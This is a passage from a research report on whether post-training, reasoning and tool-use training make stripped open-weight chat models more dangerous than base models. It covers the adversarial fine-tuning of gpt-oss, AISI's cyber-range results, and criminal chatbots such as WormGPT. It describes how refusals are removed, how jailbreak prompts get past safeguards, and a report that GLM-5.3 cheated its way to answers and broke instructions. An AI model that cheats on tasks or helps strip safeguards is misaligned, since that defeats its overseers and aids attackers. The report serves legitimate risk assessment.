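| Before reinforcement learning | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
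| After reinforcement learning | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |

The trained model could reliably solve about 12% of the problems, and the starting model about 1%. The last column is a better guide than pass@k for a novice who has to trust the answer. The starting model was already an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, so the gap reflects the effect of reinforcement learning alone, not all of post-training.

A base model can also reach the right number by faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every sample size up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier test sets, and there was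 none on Minerva. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, with some checks by hand.

Yue and colleagues had also checked for lucky answers. They read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with valid reasoning. On the filtered AIME problems, they found one for five of six. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that valid reasoning supported most correct answers in a manually inspected random sample. These findings are consistent with Wen and colleagues' because a base model can produce many flawed solutions and still occasionally produce a good one. But they make it unlikely that luck explains most of the base models' success.

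Lucky guesses are less of a concern for longer outputs. A model can guess a number between 1 and 30, but it will almost never guess a working program or a complete procedure. However, someone still has to recognize that a procedure is correct.

### Whether longer training adds new abilities

If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, a patient user with a good way to check answers can get much the same results from the base model by trying repeatedly. If it adds abilities, no realistic number of attempts will be enough to get those results from the base model.

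The evidence from short training runs favors the first view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model solved 23.5% of them on a single sampled attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the apparent gain came from formatting, which matters to an automatic grader but hardly to a person reading the answer. Longer training also produced a real improvement in reasoning, which the study describes as modest.

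Other results support a larger effect. Wen and colleagues cite one group that found statistically significant gains in pass@k at up to 1,024 attempts, including a lasting lead on recent programming problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher scores at both 1 and 256 attempts for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Its method finds problems at or beyond the limit of the base model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new approach reliable.

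A chat model trained with a stronger model as its teacher may have abilities that its own base model lacks. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts, unlike the models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Stripping such a chat model would then give a misuser abilities that repeated sampling from the base model could not.

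### Getting better answers from a base model

A user can also change how the base model generates text. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses power sampling, which favors complete answers that have high probability under the base model. It raises each answer's probability to a power, 4 in the paper, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. To approximate this, the program writes a block of text, returns to a random point, rewrites everything from there, and keeps one of the two versions based on their probabilities. It repeats this ten times per block. The method needs no further training and no way to check the answer.

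For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results were close to those of reinforcement learning:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

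Temperature is an ordinary setting that controls how strongly the model favors likely tokens. Lowering it produced about three quarters of power sampling's gain on MATH500, and a misuser can do this without special software. Power sampling generated nearly nine times as much text as a normal answer, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a variant that runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling helped much less on harder problems. It raised Qwen3-4B's MATH500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. Power sampling gave no improvement on the 2024 AIME. Their ordinary sampling already used a low temperature, which probably explains part of the difference from Karan and Du's results.

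They also found that the base and trained models' most likely next token differed at only about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's choice at those positions, and letting the base model write the rest, recovered 90.5% of the improvement. This method requires the trained model, so it can't replace it. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%. But when the team inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the way the trained model checks its work, the score fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The rest of the gain seems to depend on choosing the right token at the right position.

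Power sampling also appeals to misusers because it doesn't require a way to check answers. Karan and Du therefore also tried it on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares a model's answers to everyday requests with GPT-4 Turbo's. Power sampling raised the general Qwen2.5-7B base model's win rate from 7.1% with ordinary sampling to 8.6%, a small improvement on the kind of open-ended request that novices are likely to make.

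### Breakdowns in long answers

Long answers give a base model more chances to drift or get stuck. Zhang and colleagues found that 12.2% of the base model's AIME answers never reached a final result, and 6.7% ended in repeated text. Power sampling roughly doubled both figures, to 22.4% and 13.1%, possibly because repetitive text is very predictable. Yue and colleagues also saw base models produce badly formatted or nonsensical answers when the prompt contained no examples. The models' accuracy fell when the temperature rose above 1.

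Anyone can spot failures like these, as well as refusals and off-topic answers, and ask again. Even a novice can therefore get past several of a base model's weaknesses by trying repeatedly.

Errors in answers that look finished are harder to deal with. The base model solved only about 10% of the AIME problems on a single attempt, so well over half of its answers must have ended in a wrong result. The trained model made many such errors too. These tests did not measure factual errors in long prose, but such errors slowed participants in the 2023 hackathon even when they used a model that followed instructions.

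### What carries over to misuse

Repeated attempts should help a misuser, as they help a mathematician or programmer, on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds and the user can tell when it has. Writing some malicious code is such a task, because the user can run the program to see whether it works on their own machine, though this doesn't show whether it would work against a defended target. An expert who can check results this way may find a public base model nearly as useful as a stripped chat model, with extra computing time as the main drawback.

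Repeated sampling can't supply knowledge the model never learned. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per problem from each Pythia model, and no model solved a single competitive programming problem. They suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. If a developer has successfully filtered dangerous facts out of the pretraining data, repeated attempts shouldn't recover them.

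The mathematics experiments also isolate one part of post-training, usually in small models and on questions with short answers. A stripped chat model has learned to follow instructions as well, and it may have learned from a stronger teacher model. None of these experiments tested advice on laboratory work or compared novices with experts, so they don't measure how much reliability adds to harmful uplift.

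Reliability probably matters most when a task has several steps and the user can't check them separately. Suppose a procedure has five steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time and the stripped model 50%, as in the invented example above. A user who can check each answer and try each step up to twenty times completes the procedure with the base model about 52% of the time. A user who takes the first answer at every step, and learns only at the end whether the procedure worked, succeeds once in 100,000 tries with the base model and about once in 32 with the stripped one.

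## What reasoning and tool-use training adds

In 2022, post-training mostly taught models to answer requests in a form people liked and to refuse some of them. Developers now also use it to teach long reasoning, tool use and recovery from mistakes. These skills let a model work through a long task by itself, and base models get much less training in them. A stripped chat model from 2026 may therefore add more harmful uplift over its base model than a stripped Llama 2 chat model did in 2023.

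### Small errors over ten steps

Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which have to succeed, and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent:

P(whole task succeeds) = p¹⁰

A model with 90% reliability per step completes a ten-step task about 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. A model with 99% reliability per step completes it about 90% of the time, so a nine-point difference on single steps becomes a difference of about 55 points on the whole task.

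Recovering from errors can have the same effect. If the 90% model detects every failed step and can retry it once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time. The model's success rate on the whole task then rises from 35% to 90% without any new knowledge. If it detects only half of its failures, each step succeeds 94.5% of the time and the whole task about 57% of the time.

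With a base model, the user normally has to do this checking, which is hard for a novice. A model with tools can do some of it. The model writes a command in a fixed format, a program runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model uses that output to choose its next step. If code crashes, the model can use the error message to fix the fault without the user understanding either. This works much less well in a laboratory, where the model has only the user's reports to work from.

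A base model can write commands too, because its pretraining text includes plenty of code and technical documentation. But in a document the output usually follows the command, so a base model is likely to make up an output instead of stopping to wait for the real one. A user with some programming skill can write software that cuts the model off at the right point and show it the format with examples in the prompt. It is harder to use a prompt to show a model how to manage its time or when to give up on an approach. Some recent base models, such as Olmo 3's, at least have step-by-step reasoning in their midtraining data.

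### How much gpt-oss gains from reasoning longer

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have three levels of reasoning effort, which the user sets with a few words in the prompt. A higher level makes the model write more reasoning before it answers. The weights stay the same, so the scores that OpenAI published for gpt-oss-120b show how much the model gains from longer reasoning alone:

| Test | Low effort | High effort |
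|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad multiple-choice exam) | 85.9 | 90.0 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 67.1 | 80.1 |
| Tau-Bench Retail (customer service with software functions) | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 50.4 | 92.5 |
| AIME 2025 with tools | 72.9 | 97.9 |

Longer reasoning adds four points on MMLU, which depends heavily on recall, and 42 on AIME. At low effort, tools add 22 points on AIME. A comparison of base and chat models based on multiple-choice knowledge tests would miss most of what this training contributes. However, the model running at low effort has had the same post-training, so it can't substitute for a base model.

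### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist training data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They assumed the attacker could do a great deal of further training but could not produce a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

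The assumption matters for the comparison with base models because it means an attacker can get OpenAI's post-training only from the release. Money may not be the main obstacle to reproducing it. OpenAI says the training run for the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100s, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. An attacker with several million dollars could pay for much of that, but would also need OpenAI's data and expertise.

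The team first removed the refusals with another round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0%, and with slight changes to the training settings, the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. The team then trained it further for biology and cybersecurity.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, and used public and internal datasets on biology and chemistry. The model trailed experts most in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they added practice in that skill. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The model worked in a terminal with standard security software and could browse the web, except for sites with solutions.

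The team compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology they used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent what someone might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. In cybersecurity they used the ordinary version because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent. One result was a new test of laboratory troubleshooting.

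### The biology results

Further training made gpt-oss the strongest of the open models in biology overall, but not by much:

| Test | Trained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Trained gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (practical facts known mainly to specialists) | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (mistakes in published procedures) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
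| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about creating a biological threat) | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench (mistakes in unpublished procedures) | Worse | Clearly better |

The one-point lead over o3 is doubtful because the model card, which covers a slightly different version of gpt-oss, ranks o3 first on that test as well. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the trained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

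The long-answer test shows the effect of refusals most clearly. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but during training its score rose above the experts' baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. Much of what a misuser would gain was therefore already in the released model, including some ability to browse.

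The models were weaker at practical troubleshooting. On ProtocolQA, every model scored below 42%, the median for scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience. On TroubleshootingBench, none reached OpenAI's expert threshold of 36.4%. Taking the most common of several answers didn't help on the troubleshooting questions. A novice whose experiment has failed would probably need help with troubleshooting most.

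### The cybersecurity results

In cybersecurity, further training barely helped. On professional-level challenges, the model improved slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3. The model card gives the difference as three percentage points. On five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an entire attack, every model scored 0% without hints.

Removing refusals couldn't have made a difference, since the released model never refused in these tests. Browsing also made little difference: the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and what it found helped with the task in only 4%.

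Wallace and colleagues found that most failures had little to do with security. gpt-oss managed its time badly, misread the output of its tools, made little use of hints, and gave up too early on approaches that might have worked. OpenAI had already trained it extensively for this kind of work, so the researchers weren't surprised that practice on security challenges added little. An attacker who started from a base model would have to do that general training first.

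The team also considered an attacker who just keeps trying. They fitted a version of the pass@k formula with an extra term for attempts that tend to fail in the same way:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

An α of 1 means the attempts are independent, and a lower α means each extra attempt helps less. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. An attacker using their own computer to search public code for weaknesses might accept that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

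### What the study can say about base models

The study started from a finished reasoning model and did not test a base model. It therefore shows what an attacker could add to OpenAI's post-training, but not how much that post-training had already added. OpenAI has not published the gpt-oss base model, so outsiders can't measure that themselves.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates the lead of gpt-oss in biology, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other three models the same training. They acknowledge that this understates what an attacker could do with those models. When they compared all four models as released and without browsing, another open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

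To make the missing comparison directly, evaluators would give a base model and its chat version the same tools and tasks. They would need to put sample transcripts in the base model's prompt and use software to stop it from inventing tool outputs. DeepSeek's V4 models would suit this test because both versions are public, but the main evaluations of open-weight models in 2026 tested finished models.

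### Open-weight models in cyber tasks in 2026

Open-weight models have improved at cyber tasks since gpt-oss. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of how far open models trail the best closed ones. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

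AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and several cyber ranges. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched the older Opus 4.5. The main range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, while V4-Pro fell behind Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest closed models for cyber work.

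V4-Pro's results show that skill at short tasks doesn't guarantee success at a long one, but they don't show what the model lacked. AISI notes that a model may get stuck because it can't solve a particular security problem or because it can't sustain a long plan, and that AISI's progress records don't distinguish the two. AISI also treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

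Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven of ten.

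If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, as in the ten-step arithmetic, a model that finishes one time in ten would succeed at about 93% of the steps it tries, and one that finishes seven times in ten would succeed at about 99%. The steps are not equally hard, though. A model with 93% reliability at every step would reach step 12 on average, but K3 reached step 17, which suggests it got through the early steps more reliably and lost most of its attempts at a few difficult points. Still, a fairly small difference in per-step reliability could explain much of the gap between one success in ten and seven.

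Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, reached a similar view from separate tests in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found K3 better than GLM-5.2 at keeping track of an attack, reading tool output and recovering from failed approaches. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any challenge in the company's suite of multi-stage attacks. Irregular thinks the remaining gap to the best closed models has less to do with basic security knowledge than with reliability and efficiency over a long operation.

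If that is right, a chat model's advantage over its base should be larger in long cyber operations than in answering security questions. This is an inference, because none of these tests isolates the effect of post-training. K3 and GLM-5.2 also differ in pretraining.

K3 has clear limits. In a test that asked for working exploits for 41 real faults in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models did so for 20 of the faults on average. The Last Ones is easier than a real network, because nobody defends it and it was built with a route for the attacker to follow.

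Refusals hardly affected any of these results. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The released models' cybersecurity scores are therefore a reasonable guide to what stripped versions could do. Someone with harmful aims would have little reason to switch to the base model to avoid refusals, and it would probably be worse at long tasks.

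### More post-training on the same base

The clearest sign of what post-training can add is the difference between Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that both use the same 700-billion-parameter base model. GLM-5.3 scored 50% higher on Z.ai's own coding benchmark. Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement to more reinforcement learning and to the synthetic environments used in post-training.

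Independent tests support the claim that the model improved. The business news site KrASIA found GLM-5.3 in second place and GLM-5.2 in fifth on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of difficult software projects. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research organization Epoch AI, ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch's index of cyber ability.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that the model can build complete exploits without human help and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai. Irregular's tests give some reason for caution about the model's scores. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the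 model succeeded in multi-stage attacks but sometimes broke its instructions.

If Z.ai's account is accurate, a change in post-training alone considerably improved what the model could do. Someone with only the shared base model would have to reproduce that training to get the same benefit. However, the account comes from the developer, and it compares two finished models, so it can't show how well the base model would do with good prompts and tools.

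The lag behind closed models is a separate matter and changes quickly. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind, at the upper end of AISI's July estimate. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved a harder cyber range in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The July estimate may therefore be out of date.

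### Training a base model on a reasoning model's outputs

People who doubt that stripped chat models add much can reasonably reply that a third party can use distillation to give a base model many of the same skills, without the developer's expensive reinforcement learning. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, so when its weights are public, anyone can generate as many examples as they can pay for and train a base model to imitate them.

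According to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on existing reasoning traces from a strong model is enough to make smaller models competitive at reasoning. The paper covers models of around 32 billion parameters and lists several public datasets of such traces. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) uses the same method to train its own models. It cites the DeepSeek R1 paper's finding that imitating a large model works better for small models than reinforcement learning alone.

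*Learning to Reason* (2025) trained 12-billion-parameter base models on reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 and from gpt-oss to compare how the two reasoning styles affect accuracy and answer length. So outsiders can transfer some of gpt-oss's way of reasoning to another developer's base model. Yue and colleagues' results for a Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning suggest that such training can add abilities as well as reliability.

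Plain imitation doesn't always work well. Mistral built the reasoning versions of its Ministral 3 models from the pretrained weights in three stages: fine-tuning on short and long reasoning examples, reinforcement learning, and training on preferences between answers. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning left the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, brittle and wordy. It repeated itself a lot, and some of its answers never ended. Mistral solved this by training the model to match a stronger model's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than the finished text. Third parties can do the same with any open-weight model as the teacher, but it takes more skill than fine-tuning on a downloaded dataset.

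There is also less evidence for long tasks with tools than for reasoning problems. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* notes that developers often cut traces off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens during training. By comparison, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for an attempt at The Last Ones. A model that learns only from short, successful examples may get little practice recovering from mistakes. But Mistral included tool use in its traces, so the method isn't limited to mathematics and code.

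In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on successful security transcripts from a precursor of o3, but this distillation did not improve its performance. The result is weak evidence about base models, because gpt-oss had already learned to use tools and a base model would have much more to gain. The Decoder raised the possibility that distillation explains why Kimi K3 is so far behind American models on exploits. If so, distillation may pass on common skills more easily than the hardest ones, but this explanation relies on speculation about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

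Cheap distillation weakens the case that a developer's own chat model adds a lot to its public base, but it requires someone to have released a capable reasoning model, or at least its outputs. A misuser who can download the teacher can usually strip it and use it directly, which is easier than training a base model to imitate it and probably gives better results. Distillation matters more when a developer publishes only a base model and keeps the chat version private. That developer can't rely on the base model's lack of reasoning and tool-use training for protection if others can supply part of that training from public models.

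## Older unaligned models and the models misusers choose

Someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse doesn't need the newest chat model or its base, because models without effective refusal training have been public since at least 2021. If those older models are good enough for a task, stripping a new chat model adds little for that task, even when its developer never published a base model, but their availability is no reassurance about tasks they can't do well enough. The models that criminals and hobbyists run give some evidence of whether the older ones are good enough.

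### Early public models without safeguards

EleutherAI, the research group that later made the Pythia models, released two plain base models: GPT-J in 2021, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX in 2022, with 20 billion. The Decoder wrote in 2023 that GPT-J approached the performance of GPT-3 and could write or format simple code. That performance was modest by then, since a far smaller tuned model had already beaten plain GPT-3 in Ouyang and colleagues' comparison.

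Meta's first LLaMA followed in early 2023, and hobbyists soon tuned it. Some deleted the refusals from their instruction data, and others added harmful or sexual material. The resulting models probably answered harmful requests, but not very well, like the LLaMA that Bianchi and colleagues tuned only to be helpful.

MMLU scores give a rough idea of how much models have improved since 2023. The Llama 2 70B model that Lermen and colleagues stripped that year scored 63%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 90% at high reasoning effort in 2025. The test conditions may differ, and a knowledge exam like MMLU probably understates the improvement.

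### The same malicious requests put to several models

A better comparison gives different models the same harmful requests. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, did this with chatbots that criminals were selling in 2023. They found 14 such services on underground markets and forums, obtained nine, and tested each three times on 31 requests taken from the sellers' advertisements. They checked whether the code compiled, the emails were easy to read, and the phishing pages worked in a browser.

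They also worked out which model most of the services used, from source code, network traffic and a classifier trained to recognize each model's style. The table shows six of the services, with the share of all answers that passed each check:

| Service | Model behind it | Code that compiled | Readable emails | Working web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreedomGPT | Uncensored fine-tune of Llama 2 | 21% | 87% | 0% |
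| WolfGPT | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% | 13% |
| DarkGPT | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | 65% | 87% | 33% |
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% | 27% |

FreedomGPT is the only one of the six that used an open-weight model. It wrote readable emails as often as DarkGPT and more often than EscapeGPT, but none of its web pages worked. On code, it did about as well as BadGPT. FreedomGPT produced code for 90% of the requests, but less than a quarter of that code compiled. BadGPT produced code for only 35%, but about 63% of it compiled. Removing refusals would have helped BadGPT's users much more than FreedomGPT's, because BadGPT mostly refused, while FreedomGPT lacked ability.

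These numbers are rough, because the email and web page columns are each based on five requests, or 15 answers per service, and a program that compiles may still do nothing useful. When Lin and colleagues asked the nine services for exploits for two specific vulnerabilities, 22 of the 50 answers compiled and none worked.

Readable emails aren't necessarily convincing either. In a survey of 83 people, participants recognized 78% of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of ordinary phishing emails written before GPT-3.5 came out. Participants didn't see sender addresses or links, which people normally use to judge an email. But even a mediocre model may be good enough for bulk email, because senders can accept a lower success rate if each extra message costs almost nothing.

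A model needs hardly any ability to produce some kinds of harmful text. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined a public chatbot that imitates Hitler. Its developer had tuned a small Pythia base model (410 million parameters) on his speeches, books and letters. The chatbot answered nearly all of 192 hateful prompts and averaged about 4 out of 5 for harmfulness, whereas GPT-4.1 nano and a small Qwen chat model refused over 90% of them. The score measures how offensive the text was, not whether it would persuade anyone.

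How old the alternative model is therefore matters much more for some tasks than for others. A misuser who wants insults or spam already had a workable model in 2021 or 2023, and a newly stripped one mostly offers better style. But the old models have almost no chance of producing working malware or carrying out the long network attacks on which 2026 models have made progress. Subtracting GPT-J's chance of success on such a task from a new release's leaves nearly the same number, so the comparison mostly measures the new model's absolute ability.

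### The models behind WormGPT

WormGPT is the best-known case of criminals using an old base model. According to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), its creator announced it on an underground forum in March 2023, released it in June and closed it on August 8, the day a journalist published his identity. Subscriptions cost roughly €60 to €100 a month.

The email security company SlashNext gained access to WormGPT in July 2023 and reported that it was based on GPT-J, according to a company post quoted by Security Affairs. SlashNext asked it for an email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice and called the result "remarkably persuasive", as quoted in The Record's *By criminals, for criminals*. The seller reportedly trained the model further on malware data but never disclosed what the data contained. WormGPT was therefore probably a tuned base model,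 and SlashNext's test suggests that a two-year-old model with 6 billion parameters was capable enough to write fraud emails.

The evidence that customers were satisfied is weaker. Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in cryptocurrency payments to WormGPT between July and September 2023. They also paid for access themselves and never received it, and other buyers complained of the same thing. The payments show that people wanted a chatbot without refusals, but not that GPT-J satisfied them.

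Sellers' claims about their models are also unreliable. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* repeats a report that EscapeGPT ran on GPT-J, although the traffic that *Malla* had monitored pointed to GPT-3.5. Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality* warns that many supposed criminal models may be just ChatGPT with a jailbreak prompt, sold to customers who could have done the same themselves.

Others reused the WormGPT name for newer models. Simonovich gained access to two variants, advertised in October 2024 and February 2025, and got them to output their instructions. The first appeared to run on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The second sent its users' requests to xAI's Grok, with instructions meant to get around Grok's safeguards. Chatbots can misidentify their underlying model, but the first also output technical details that matched Mixtral. CyberInsider reports that a later version, WormGPT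 4, seems to run on a model that is either heavily fine-tuned or permanently jailbroken, but it doesn't name the model.

GPT-J was still available for free when these sellers chose Mixtral and Grok. They evidently expected a newer model to work or sell better, which is evidence against treating GPT-J as an equal substitute. But neither variant shows that stripping was necessary. The Grok version used an unstripped hosted model, and Mistral had published Mixtral's base weights as well as a chat version.

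### What people download

Criminal services are few, and researchers see only those that advertise. Model repositories provide a much larger sample. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* looked for uncensored models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, using data up to July 2025. The study traced about 17,000 models to the models and datasets they came from, and trained a classifier to infer which ones lacked safeguards. The classifier flagged 11,598. This count includes base models, because nobody had trained them to refuse.

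The ten most downloaded models on their list divide up as follows, using this report's terms:

| Type | Models in the top ten | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Mistral 7B, GPT-J and three GPT-Neo models | 50.1 million |
| Developer's own chat models | Two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct | 22.6 million |
| Tuned base models | Zephyr, Pygmalion and StarChat | 12.5 million |
| Stripped chat models | None | 0 |

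The five base models account for 59% of the downloads in the table and about 28% of the downloads of all 11,598 models, based on the average the paper gives. GPT-J alone had 5.9 million downloads. The top ten includes no stripped chat models, though one might have expected at least one if people had needed them to get an unrestricted model.

But most of these downloads probably have nothing to do with misuse. Developers build ordinary products on Mistral 7B, and small GPT-Neo models are useful for testing software. Older models have also had years to accumulate downloads, whereas refusal ablation only became popular in 2024. By July 2025, 548 of the listed models had been made by refusal ablation and 1,620 by training or fine-tuning. Another 8,647 were compressed copies, which need less memory and so run on cheaper computers.

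The same paper offers a rare comparison of uncensored models published by the public rather than made by researchers. The team randomly selected 12 models for each production method and gave each model 55 harmful prompts. The trained or fine-tuned models answered 78% of the prompts and those with ablated refusals answered 68%, with harmfulness scores of 4.4 and 4.3 out of 5. Both answer rates are well below the 98% or more that careful researchers have reached, so a novice who downloads a stripped model may get one that still refuses fairly often. The two groups came from different parent models, so the ten-point gap doesn't prove that either method is better.

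Operators of uncensored websites also seemed to care about more than general ability. The team identified the models behind 52 such sites, most of which offered sexual role-play; ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The most common uncensored model, used by 18 sites, was MythoMax, a 13-billion-parameter role-play model derived from Llama 2. In about 85% of cases, the operators had picked a model whose stated specialty matched their service. Operators of role-play sites apparently valued a suitable style more than newer reasoning skills.

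### Supply and convenience since 2024

A later survey, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models on Hugging Face for the period from January 2024 to early March 2026. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. Hugging Face has since removed one of these accounts, but copies remain on other accounts and sites, so taking down the original does little to limit access.

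Stripping chat models has also become much easier. Before November 2025, producers uploaded about 89 original uncensored models a month. A new tool then reduced refusal removal to a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. By early 2026, the tool accounted for 54% of new originals. Since it works by removing refusals, most of its output should be stripped chat models. The earlier download figures end in July 2025, before this change.

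More supply didn't lead directly to more use. 10a Labs also found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The increase began before the new tool appeared and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command. Ollama appeared in the instructions of 43% of the projects, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%.

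Convenience probably also explains why 30% of the projects were built on the Dolphin family of models, which Ollama offers by default. One developer built both a hacking assistant and a malware generator on Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral, although newer uncensored models were available by the end of the survey. Across the collection, 41% of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop or gaming computer. Typical users therefore get much less help than the strongest stripped model could give them, but a determined attacker can rent the hardware to run a large one.

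10a Labs classed 25% of the GitHub projects as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. A language model sorted the Hugging Face results and no one checked its work, so the counts are approximate. The survey also counts repositories, not downloads, and doesn't separate tuned base models from stripped chat models, so it's a poor guide to which kind people prefer.

None of these studies measured harm. A download may come from a researcher, a novelist, a company filtering spam or an automated script, and one download can serve thousands of people through a website. Uplift also depends on what users would have done without the model, which download counts don't show. If Dolphin disappeared, its users might switch to another uncensored model and lose nothing, jailbreak a commercial one, or give up.

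### Safeguarded models that comply anyway

Misusers can also get around a released chat model's refusals. *Malla* found 198 malicious chatbots on two public platforms for building custom assistants, and only two used an uncensored model. The rest ran on commercial models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude. The platforms mainly offered commercial models, so this partly reflects which models were easiest to get. Still, many people who wanted a malicious assistant in 2023 settled for using a jailbreak prompt with a commercial model.

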